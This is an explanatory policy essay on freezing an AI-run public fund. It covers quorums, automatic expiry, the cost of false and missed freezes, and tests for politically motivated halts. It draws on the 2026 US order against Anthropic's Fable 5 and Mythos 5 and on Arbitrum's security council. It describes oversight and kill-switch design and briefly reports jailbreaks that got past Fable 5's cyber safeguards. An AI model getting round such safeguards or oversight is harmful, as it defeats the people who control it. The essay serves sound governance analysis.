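# Multi-party and time-limited freezes of an AI-run public fund: preventing political abuse without losing the power to stop a failure

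## What it means to freeze an AI-run public fund

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of shares, bonds and other assets that a state owns and invests for its citizens. Norway keeps its oil and gas savings in one, and Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from another. No AI-run public fund exists yet. Unlike these funds, it would own much of the country's productive capital (the companies, plants and data centres that generate its income), so many households would live partly on its payouts. It would also have an AI fund manager, an AI system that decides and executes investments under a mandate that people set.

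Someone has to be able to stop an AI-run public fund when it goes wrong. But the same power can be used for other reasons, and a governing party that could freeze the fund at will could put pressure on every household that receives money from it. The fund therefore needs a freeze that officials can impose quickly in a real failure, but that no single faction (a group of officials who act together for a shared political advantage) can impose alone. Four safeguards recur in related fields such as securities regulation and emergency law: a quorum (several people must agree), automatic expiry, a duty to give public reasons, and review by an independent body. How well any of them would work depends on what a freeze does to a fund.

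### How near such a fund is

No AI runs a public fund. The AI systems that manage money on their own manage very little of it, and the big public funds have human managers.

CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) usefully distinguishes tools that inform a decision from "agentic" systems, which evaluate, decide and act within preset limits without a person triggering each action. Few funds are fully agentic. In October 2026, fewer than half a dozen exchange-traded funds left everything from research to stock selection to AI, according to CNA's *AI-powered stock funds bet bots can pick stocks faster*. Together they held about $30 million in an industry of nearly $17 trillion. A hedge fund from the new firm Poesis goes almost as far. Its agents choose the shares and when to buy or sell, while the founders' team sets limits and approves trades, as The Insider's *Бывшие управляющие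 Capital Group и Goldman Sachs запускают хедж-фонд* relays from Bloomberg. Poesis also ran a one-week trial in which teams of agents managed two strategies with no human involvement. Both stayed within their mandates, but a week is unlikely to include the kind of rare event that a freeze is meant for.

Public funds are more cautious. Officials of Norway's $2.1 trillion fund said in March 2026 that AI agents would eventually make limited decisions on their own, but not yet, because the tools still make errors (Geo News, *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions*, 2026). Kazakhstan's state fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has given an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board, which is still far from letting it execute trades. The fund's *Board of Directors* page (2025) lists SKAI as one of eight members of the board, which the prime minister chairs.

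The most concrete plan for public ownership is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion, and a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list, and once confirmed by the Senate, they would manage the fund and vote its shares. OpenAI had floated a looser idea in April, which The Next Web (2026) summarises as a nationally managed fund, partly seeded by AI companies, that would invest in AI firms and in businesses adopting AI and pay the returns to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls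 its proposals early and exploratory, and Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* criticises the fund's mechanisms as vague. Having an AI manage either fund would be a further step.

### What a freeze is, and what it is not

A freeze is a temporary, reversible order that stops the AI fund manager from making some or all transactions. The keyholders are the people whose approval counts towards giving, renewing or lifting the order. The freeze does not change the mandate, the holdings or the AI system, so lifting it restores the earlier situation, apart from any market changes in the meantime.

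Trading firms already have something similar to a freeze, the kill switch. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), US and EU rules on algorithmic trading call for one, along with risk limits that apply before an order goes out. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes logic that halts orders once market conditions or the model's behaviour leave an approved range, and observes that the research literature rarely specifies such mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce them. A freeze may well take effect through such a switch, but that leaves open the politically important question of who decides to use it. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) argues that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that human oversight has to mean an actual decision right and a response window. It also points out that the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on model risk does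 not cover agentic AI. That guidance addresses banks in any case, so a public fund would have to write its own rules.

Permanent shutdown and dismissal both resemble a freeze, but a freeze leaves open whether the fund will replace the AI system. A permanent shutdown takes the system out of service for good and obliges the fund to find another way of investing. In a dismissal, the fund ends the contract and another firm or model takes over. Even a short stop can be difficult to carry out when the system comes from an outside supplier. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, warn banks that the power to take a vendor's system offline often belongs to the vendor, unless the contract says otherwise. A keyholder's order to freeze the fund would have little effect if the supplier had no duty to obey it.

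A freeze stops only the fund from trading, whereas in a market-wide trading halt an exchange or regulator stops everyone, usually after a steep fall in prices. Other investors keep trading during a freeze, and if they know about it, they can trade against a very large holder that cannot respond.

A change of mandate, by contrast, alters what the manager may do while it is running. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) proposes to govern AI agents through the investment policy statement, the document in which institutional investors set out their aims and limits. The statement would contain hard limits, such as which assets the fund may hold and how far it may stray from its benchmark, and soft targets for return, volatility and losses. The agents would have to flag and justify any breach of a soft target. A faction that wants the fund to buy more government debt, for example, needs a new mandate.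 A freeze cannot directly give it one, though the faction might use a freeze as leverage.

### What stops and what has to go on

The narrowest freeze lets the AI fund manager close positions but not open or enlarge any. This suits a system that is accumulating risk, but it does not stop one from selling good assets at bad prices. To prevent that, the keyholders would have to stop all trades, leaving the fund with whatever it holds at that moment. If they suspect theft or a hijacked system, they can instead block cash and securities from leaving the fund's accounts while trading inside them continues.

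Share votes need separate treatment. Under the Sanders bill, the public would own half of each large AI company, and the commissioners would use the votes to block decisions they thought harmful. If an AI fund manager cast those votes and a freeze covered them, the private shareholders would decide alone. A faction could therefore gain more from stopping such a fund's votes than from stopping its trades.

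Some payments have to continue under any freeze. Citizens expect their income on the usual day. The fund also has to settle trades it agreed before the freeze by handing over the cash or securities it promised, because failing to do so causes problems for whoever was counting on them. It has to meet margin calls too. When the fund has borrowed to invest, or holds derivatives, and the position loses value, the lender or clearing house demands more collateral at short notice. If the collateral does not arrive, the other side may close the position at whatever price it can get. A freeze that blocked every outgoing payment could therefore cause forced sales during the crisis it was supposed to contain.

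### Why a freeze needs a fallback mode

A frozen fund still owns its assets, and their prices keep moving. Its hedges gradually stop matching the positions they protect, and its bonds mature into cash that earns little.

The best-documented case, which involves no AI, is the freeze of the Libyan Investment Authority, Libya's sovereign wealth fund. The UN Security Council froze the fund's foreign assets in 2011 to keep Muammar al-Qadhafi from plundering it during the civil war. His regime fell within months, but the freeze is still in force. International Crisis Group's *Frozen Billions* (2025) reports that maturing investments turned into cash, which the fund could not reinvest and which lost value to inflation. The fund also could not sell a holding whose business was failing. It also reports that outside managers kept charging for work that the sanctions forbade them to do. On one subsidiary's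 frozen portfolio, they collected $178.89 million between 2011 and 2023, while the portfolio grew by $3.29 million.

How much the fund lost overall is in dispute. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya found in 2024 that the frozen assets had grown since 2011 and that the fund had overstated its missed gains. The freeze also partly achieved its purpose. Libya's central bank and national oil company came off the sanctions list early, and both faced persistent allegations of corruption and misappropriation. International Crisis Group reports that the wealth fund avoided trouble on that scale. This asset freeze was imposed from abroad and lasted years, so it is no guide to what a stop of a few hours would cost. It does show that inaction costs money, and that the amount depends heavily on what the rules allow during the freeze.

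The Council did not allow the fund to reinvest its idle cash until January 2025, almost fourteen years into the freeze. The UN Security Council Committee concerning Libya later set out the terms in *Implementation Assistance Notice # 8* (2026). With the Committee's approval, the fund may put cash into low-risk time deposits and fixed-income instruments, and all earnings stay frozen. Routine rollovers of an approved arrangement need no new notice, but a change of product, risk profile or main counterparty does. Reasonable fees may continue, and member states report on the investments every year.

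That is close to a working fallback mode, which is a simple, pre-agreed way of running the fund while the AI fund manager is frozen, but a fallback mode should exist before anyone needs it. Duffus and May, who work for a compliance vendor and so have an interest in the subject, argue that a kill switch is useless in practice if managers will not disable a failing system because essential work would stop with it. They suggest keeping that work going through manual processing, fallback rules, reduced operations or alternative systems. In their firm's survey of 230 US banking professionals, about 72% named either kill-switch protocols or the reporting of AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared.

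For a public fund, manual processing may be the weakest of these options. Norway's fund employs about 700 people, who could presumably run it without AI. Poesis hopes to manage billions with fewer than 100. A fund that has replaced most of its staff with an AI fund manager cannot hand the full job back to people at an hour's notice, so its fallback mode has to be simple enough for a small team. The team would pay citizens from a cash reserve, meet margin calls, settle outstanding trades, roll over deposits, and otherwise leave the portfolio alone. A 5% annual dividend on $7 trillion would require about $29 billion a month from the reserve.

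### Two ways to get it wrong

A false freeze is one that keyholders order, by mistake or for political reasons, when no failure warrants it. A missed freeze is a real failure that nobody stops in time. This includes cases where the freeze comes too late, because trading failures can do most of their damage in minutes.

A failing AI fund manager often looks like a healthy one, so keyholders cannot reliably avoid both errors. CFA Institute gives the example of a portfolio that slowly builds up concentrated risk without any single trade breaching a limit. It also cites Two Sigma, an investment firm that paid $90 million to settle charges after a researcher altered live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes failures in which every component, from the data feed to portfolio construction, works as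 intended.

When the evidence is this ambiguous, reducing false freezes tends to increase missed failures. Suppose the keyholders watch a single warning score that averages 0 in healthy hours and 2 in failing hours, and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If they freeze the fund whenever the score passes 1, they freeze it in 16% of healthy hours and miss 16% of failing ones. If they wait for a score of 2, they freeze it in only about 2% of healthy hours but miss half of the failing ones. Requiring more signatures has a similar effect to requiring a higher score.

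Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence. If failing hours averaged 4 instead of 2, a threshold of 2 would hold each error to about 2%. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* proposes tying a kill switch to confidence signals from inside the model rather than to the model's reported confidence. Such proposals are attractive because they could provide better evidence. A good fallback mode doesn't change the number of false freezes, but it makes each one less harmful.

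How to balance the errors depends on what each costs. In an illustrative example, a fund loses $2 billion an hour when its AI manager fails and $1 billion for each day that a freeze lasts. Seven keyholders can order a freeze, and the governing party appointed three of them. For scale, the Sanders dividend would come to roughly $1 billion a day.

In this fund, half an hour of unchecked failure costs as much as a whole day of freezing. Suppose the keyholders think there is a probability p that the AI fund manager is failing, and that they need a day to find out. Leaving it running costs p × $48 billion on average; freezing it costs $1 billion whatever the truth turns out to be. The two are equal when p is 1/48, or about 2%. A shorter or longer inquiry gives the same answer, because both costs grow in proportion to time. (A fixed cost for each freeze, such as a shock to public confidence, would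 push the threshold up.)

So keyholders who cared only about expected losses would freeze the fund at a 2% chance of failure. Of the freezes they ordered at that threshold, about 47 in 48 would be false. Honest keyholders could defend every one of them, but the low threshold also makes it easier to justify an abusive freeze, a false freeze that a faction orders for its own advantage, because a 2% chance of failure is easy to allege. The governing party's three keyholders are only one short of a majority.

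## What makes a halt politically motivated

Honest keyholders who freeze the fund whenever they see a 2% chance of failure will nearly always turn out to be wrong, so a freeze that proves unnecessary is poor evidence of abuse. Four tests might separate an honest mistake from a political act: why the keyholders ordered the halt, who gains from it, whether a neutral body with the same facts would have ordered it, and whether the keyholders followed the proper procedure. The tests often give conflicting results, and a careful faction can pass most of them.

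### The four tests

People usually use "political" to describe a motive, and US courts have an established test for proving one. A recent case involved Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and had refused to let the US military use them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. Anthropic first had to show that its speech was a substantial motivating factor. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same steps anyway, not merely that it could have.

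The "would have" standard deals sensibly with mixed motives, since a keyholder may dislike the fund and still be right that it is failing. But motive is hard to prove, and Anthropic's case had an unusual amount of evidence. Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "arrogance". An official wrote the risk assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced its conclusion, and the government's justification shifted during the lawsuit. Keyholders who have read the ruling will keep their reasons to themselves, which will make such evidence harder to find.

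Judging a halt by who gains from it avoids having to establish intent, but almost every halt benefits somebody, so reviewers would wrongly class honest freezes that happen to suit the government as political. They would also miss gains that are hard to see. The court found that the measures against Anthropic were meant to make a public example of it, and a faction could likewise freeze the fund mainly to show companies what it can do to them.

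The neutral-body test concerns the decision, not the people who made it. In the illustrative fund, a freeze passes if a body with no stake in the outcome would have put the chance of failure above about 2%. The result is a guess unless such a body exists and has seen all the evidence. The test also covers only one freeze at a time. Suppose 20 alarms a year are serious enough to justify a freeze, and the governing party's keyholders push for a freeze only on the two that come shortly before a vote. A neutral body would approve both freezes, even though the keyholders chose them for political reasons.

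Procedure is the easiest thing to check, and skipped steps can also be evidence of motive. In Anthropic's case, the rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from the official negotiating the disputed contract. However, people also skip steps in real emergencies. The court accepted that urgency can excuse a lack of notice, for instance when a suspected terrorist group would move its money if warned, though a general appeal to national security was not enough. Stopping an AI fund manager that is losing $2 billion an hour would surely be urgent enough. Correct procedure doesn't rule out abuse either, because a faction with enough keyholders can follow every step and still misuse the power to halt the fund.

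### Four hard cases

Suppose keyholders freeze the fund two weeks before an election and cite a real but small anomaly. A neutral body would freeze the fund only if the anomaly put the chance of failure above the 2% threshold, but nobody can measure the risk of a rare failure finely enough to tell 1% from 3%. It is also unclear whether the governing party would gain, because the freeze might make it look vigilant or might frighten voters who live partly on the dividend. The length of the freeze is better evidence of motive. An anomaly that justifies a day of checking does not justify a 14-day freeze, at a cost of $14 billion, unless the checks find something.

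The gain test works better when a freeze stops the fund from selling its stake in a firm whose owner finances the governing party. The beneficiary is obvious, and one can ask whether the keyholders would have stopped an equally large sale of shares in an unconnected firm. Even so, the AI fund manager may really have mispriced the shares. Corrupt keyholders can also easily hide what they are doing by freezing the whole fund, so that the sale is one of thousands of blocked trades.

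In another case, a new government dislikes a lawful investment policy, such as holding shares in arms manufacturers, and its allies get the fund frozen. The ministers may be sincere and open about what they are doing, nobody may profit, and the required number of keyholders may sign. Because nothing has failed, only the neutral-body test identifies this freeze as politically motivated.

Refusing to freeze the fund can also be politically motivated. For example, the AI manager might be dumping shares in companies that employ much of the workforce in an opposition region, while the governing party's keyholders decline to sign a freeze. Three hours of delay could cost $6 billion. The procedure test would not catch this, because not signing breaks no rule. Motive would be even harder to prove than usual, because a keyholder can always claim that the evidence looked weak. A neutral body could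 judge the refusal fairly well if there were a record of what the keyholders knew and when. A fund could therefore make every keyholder register a yes or no on each serious alarm. That record would also reveal a habit of freezing only before elections.

### Should an elected government be able to halt the fund on purpose?

The freeze over arms shares raises the more basic question of why an elected government should not halt the fund for political reasons. The public owns the fund and gives it instructions through elections. Suppose a party wins an election after promising to keep the power grid in national ownership, but the AI fund manager is about to sell the grid, as its old mandate allows. The sale would be permanent and might be finished within hours, whereas a new mandate could take months. A freeze could stop the sale in time and be reversed later. Leaving the decision to unelected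 keyholders would not be neutral either, because deciding which losses count as a failure is partly a political judgement, and voters can at least remove a government that misuses its power.

This is a good argument for letting governments set the fund's policy, but a freeze is a poor way to do it because it only stops the fund. If a government froze the fund for the 60 days it needed to pass a new mandate, the freeze would cost $60 billion before the policy changed. Meanwhile, the government could bargain privately with anyone who wanted the freeze lifted. A change of mandate is public, applies to all companies alike and gives opponents a specific proposal to argue against. For emergencies like the power grid, the legislature could let ministers hold one named asset for a few weeks while it debates, much as some countries let ministers openly override the central bank.

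A government without the votes to change the mandate would gain nothing from this arrangement, but it would also lack the democratic authority the argument depends on. The judge in Anthropic's case made a similar distinction. The military was free to choose another AI supplier, but not to impose sweeping penalties on the company for criticising the government.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

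A separate US order, in June 2026, is the closest real case to a disputed freeze of an AI system. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to vetted organisations that used it to find and repair software flaws. Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June and added that other companies' models worried him too.

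On Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic only 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and from then on it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so by 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for all customers. The lawyer Charlie Bullock argues in Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026) that the administration must have known this was the company's only option.

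Lutnick gave legal grounds but hardly any facts. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he invoked a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. He did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. Anthropic wrote that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later.

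Officials made their case through the press and social media. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, wrote that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's cyber capabilities. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the government had acted reluctantly, as Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports. Another official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Trust was already low. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had revoked that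 access without being threatened.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known flaws. It argued that nobody could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. A source close to the company told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models had found the same flaws in its own tests. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same.

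The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick cited "significant progress" and cleared Mythos 5 for approved US organisations. Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) puts their number at about 100. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That order makes some sense because only Mythos users are vetted.

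On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, at the price of refusing more harmless requests. It had also promised to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that his letter contained no criteria for doing so and no right to notice or appeal. (The law firm had represented a customer that sued over the order.)

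### What the tests make of the June order

The evidence on motive is mixed. Hegseth celebrated the order online. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to run the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that even if the security concern was legitimate, the order smacked of a vendetta. An official complained to Axios that Anthropic "screwed us", but the complaint was about how the company had handled a security matter, and a White House official said the Pentagon dispute was unrelated. The White House had also led an earlier attempt to repair relations.

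Under the "would have" standard, the test is whether Commerce would have treated a friendlier company the same way. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, objects that Commerce put no such control on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although the same technique worked on it. But Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, so officials had reason to worry more about a gap in Fable's safeguards. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. That request came before launch, though, while Anthropic got a binding order three days after launch.

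Who gained from the halt is weak evidence of whether it was politically motivated. Anthropic's competitors may have won some customers, but Amazon, which raised the alarm, had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. The government gained promises of early access to future models, which would suit officials whether they wanted safety or control.

No neutral body ruled on the order. The nearest thing to outside evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff had built a jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours and made "substantial progress" towards one that worked across many tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). That supports the government's doubts about the safeguards. But by Anthropic's account, Commerce's own testing centre later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. A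 neutral body might well have demanded a quick fix, but it seems less likely that it would have barred every foreigner in the world, unless it had evidence that the public has not seen.

The order may have followed the required procedure. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed it and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reports. Kessler also said that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and not on a phone call. Whether export law covers the order is disputed. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework plausible but the facts unclear. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which Commerce did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. The customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a court to strike the order down, as The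 Next Web (2026) reported, but dropped the suit once access returned. Even a politically motivated department could easily follow this procedure, because it lets one department act by private letter, with no published reasons and no end date.

The public record therefore neither establishes bad faith nor rules it out. The evidence supports little beyond Shanahan's reading, that the concern was real but still looked like a vendetta.

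### Why designs limit procedure and duration instead

If outsiders cannot settle the motive behind such a well-documented order, a fund should not rely on settling it during a freeze. Even with Hegseth's posts in evidence, the ruling on the supply-chain measures came 181 days after the first of them. At $1 billion a day, a freeze of that length would cost the illustrative fund $181 billion. Courts can issue provisional orders sooner, and the same judge had temporarily blocked the measures earlier in the case (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). But the June order ended before any court ruled on it.

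Limits on procedure and duration work without any finding about motive. Anyone can immediately check whether enough keyholders have signed and whether the time has run out, without accusing a minister of lying. If every freeze ends after a day unless the keyholders renew it, an abusive freeze that isn't renewed costs $1 billion, the same as an honest mistake. To keep the fund frozen for the two weeks before an election, a faction would have to win 13 renewals, and its failure to find a fault would be harder to excuse each time.

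Such limits do not prevent a political refusal to freeze, and requiring extra signatures can make one easier by giving a faction more chances to withhold consent. Extra signatures also slow down honest keyholders, which costs the fund money when its AI manager really is failing.

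## How many keyholders must agree, and who they should be

Whether an extra signature is worth the delay depends on how reliably each keyholder responds, and even more on how many vote together.

### The two errors when keyholders act independently

Under an m-of-n rule, a freeze takes effect once at least m of the n keyholders approve it. Let p now stand for the chance that a keyholder signs in time during a real failure, and q for the chance that one signs when nothing is wrong. Even honest keyholders have a p below 1, because they sleep, travel and misread evidence. If they decide independently, the number of signatures follows a binomial distribution:

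- Chance of a missed freeze = the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for k from 0 to m − 1
- Chance of a false freeze = the sum of C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for k from m to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. The first sum covers every way of getting too few signatures in a real failure, and the second covers every way of getting enough signatures in a false alarm.

Suppose that the illustrative fund's seven keyholders each have p = 0.7 and q = 0.05.

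| Signatures needed (m) | Real failures missed | False alarms that lead to a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 35% | under 0.001% |

Requiring four signatures instead of three makes false freezes about 20 times rarer, but they were already rare. It also raises the share of real failures the keyholders miss from one in 35 to one in eight.

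In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out the best threshold for a committee that screens investment projects. Approving a good project corresponds here to freezing the fund in a real failure. Their best quorum is the smallest number of signatures that makes approval worth the risk. If exactly k of n keyholders sign, the odds that the failure is real change by a factor of (p/q)ᵏ × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))ⁿ⁻ᵏ. With the numbers above, each signature multiplies the odds by 14 and each missing signature by about 0.32. Two signatures out of seven therefore leave a failure slightly less likely than before. Three raise the odds 27-fold, and four about 1,200-fold.

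Since a day of failure costs the fund 48 times as much as a day's freeze, two signatures are enough if more than about one alarm in 30 is real, and three are enough if at least about one in 1,300 is. If the keyholders all wanted the same thing, they would rarely have reason to wait for a majority of four.

Sah and Stiglitz assume that committee members want the same thing and differ only in their judgement. The fund can't rely on that assumption, because the governing party appoints three of the seven keyholders.

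### When three keyholders vote as one

If those three form a faction, they can freeze the fund by themselves whenever m is 3 or less. At m = 4 they need one of the other four keyholders to sign. The chance that at least one of the four signs without cause is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, which is more than 900 times the 0.02% in the table. If the faction tries again at each alarm, its chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts is 56%.

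The faction might instead want a real failure to continue. At m = 4, all four of the other keyholders must then sign in time, which happens with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the keyholders miss the failure 76% of the time. At m = 5 they always miss it, because the faction can block any freeze.

The same reasoning applies to a faction of any size b. To keep the faction from freezing the fund alone, m must be greater than b. To let everyone else freeze it without the faction, m can be at most n − b. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2b + 1. Protecting against a faction of three therefore takes at least seven keyholders, and with exactly seven, the quorum must be four.

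Engineers use the same arithmetic for faulty equipment. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) explains that an automatic shutdown system can fail by stopping a plant for no reason or by not stopping it in an emergency. A common arrangement requires two out of three devices to call for a shutdown. This is the faction rule with b = 1, since one bad device can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. Requiring two out of two would reduce false shutdowns further, but Kenexis' *Comparison of voting arrangements in SIS* warns that such a system is twice as likely as a single device to fail to stop the plant, because either device can block the shutdown. If each device has a 1% chance of not responding, two-out-of-two voting fails about 2% of the time and two-out-of-three about 0.03%.

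The cryptographer Adi Shamir reached the same numbers for secret keys in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). His scheme splits a key into n pieces, any k of which restore it. With n = 2k − 1, the owners can lose k − 1 pieces and still recover the key, and a thief who steals k − 1 pieces learns nothing about the key.

Satisfying the rule only makes it possible to resist a faction. How often the keyholders succeed depends on the other members, as these variants of the fund show:

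| Quorum | Faction | p of the others | Abusive freeze succeeds | Real failure missed if the faction refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 3 | 0.7 | 18.5% | 76% |
| 4 of 7 | 2 | 0.7 | 2.3% | 47% |
| 5 of 9 | 3 | 0.7 | 3.3% | 58% |
| 5 of 11 | 3 | 0.7 | 5.7% | 19% |
| 4 of 7 | 3 | 0.95 | 18.5% | 18.5% |

Taking one seat away from the governing party helps against both abusive freezes and refusals, and so does adding four independent members while raising the quorum by only one. Making the existing members easier to reach helps just as much against refusals but does nothing against abusive freezes. Reducing those with the same members would require making the independent ones harder to fool, which means a lower q.

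### Shared mistakes

Keyholders can all make the same mistake without conspiring. If all seven read the single warning score from the earlier example and sign for a freeze when the score passes 1, either all of them sign or none do. Both error rates then stay at 16% whatever the quorum.

Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use *BTP 7-19* (2020) to assess whether such a failure could disable a safety function or trigger it needlessly. A system can also behave differently from what its formal voting rule suggests. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine that shut down when only one controller failed, even though it used two-out-of-three voting.

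Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model each member's judgement as a shared component plus a private one, with a correlation of ρ between members. If each member is right with probability p, the error rate of a majority vote levels off at Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ) as the committee grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.6, one keyholder would miss 30% of real failures, and an unlimited number voting by majority would still miss about 25%.

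A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for AI models. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as fact-checking and code review. Among openly available models, those from different families had correlations of about 0.6, while repeated answers from the same model were almost perfectly correlated. People may be more independent, but keyholders will probably ask AI models whether the AI fund manager is failing. Buying those models from different developers may not help much, because Li and Hai found no clear link between belonging to the same family and making the same errors after adjusting for capability and task.

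A unanimous vote to freeze the fund can be weaker evidence of a real failure than a divided one, if false alarms make keyholders agree more than real failures do. A faulty data feed could have this effect by alarming everyone at once. Giving the keyholders different evidence would be safer. For example, one could see the custodian bank's records and another the reports from the fund's trading partners.

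In Li and Hai's results, correlation still matters less than how serious each of the two errors is. Choosing a threshold to suit the seriousness of each error, and then allowing for correlation, reduced losses by about 16% compared with majority voting. More than four-fifths of that improvement came from the first step alone.

### Arbitrum's nine-of-twelve council

Some of the best evidence on how a quorum works under pressure comes from Arbitrum, a network that handles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Holders of its token vote on its rules through an organisation called the ArbitrumDAO and elect a 12-member Security Council. In an emergency, the council can replace the network's core software immediately if nine members sign.

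Under Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, voters should not elect more than three people tied to one organisation, so that no organisation can control or veto a decision. An m-of-n quorum withstands up to m − 1 members who want to abuse the power and up to n − m who refuse to use it. A nine-of-twelve quorum therefore withstands eight abusers but only three refusers, so three members from one organisation cannot block a decision by themselves. Stronger protection against abuse than against refusal makes sense for a power that could be used to take people's money.

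L2BEAT, a research group that follows security councils closely, finds in *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) that Arbitrum's is hard to capture. The company that runs the network cannot count on any member to sign automatically, and members often argue at length over proposals. L2BEAT also sees protection in members' ability to block a veto by staying away. The council can veto upgrades that token holders have approved, but the veto fails if four members are absent. Signatures can be traced to members, but nobody can tell whether a missing member was opposed or just unavailable, so someone under pressure to sign can resist without openly defying anyone.

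This ambiguity would be more dangerous in the fund. If Arbitrum's members fail to turn up for a veto, the voters' decision goes ahead, whereas if the fund's keyholders fail to turn up, a failing AI manager keeps trading. A faction that wants this could claim that its members were unreachable, which strengthens the case for recording every keyholder's yes or no. Honest members could then no longer hide their votes, so they would need another protection against pressure, such as a fixed term that the government cannot cut short.

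The quorum has to be a fixed number out of all the seats, even though this makes every absence count as a refusal. If only the keyholders who responded were counted, and two of the four independent members were asleep, the faction's three votes would be a majority of five.

A high quorum also requires members who are unusually easy to reach. If each of Arbitrum's members had a 70% chance of signing in time, the council would reach nine signatures only 49% of the time. At 90%, it would do so 97% of the time. According to *Security Council Members*, a post on its forum, Arbitrum pays its members $5,000 a month in tokens, expects them to be reachable in an emergency and wants them spread across time zones. Even so, L2BEAT considers the council too slow for some emergencies.

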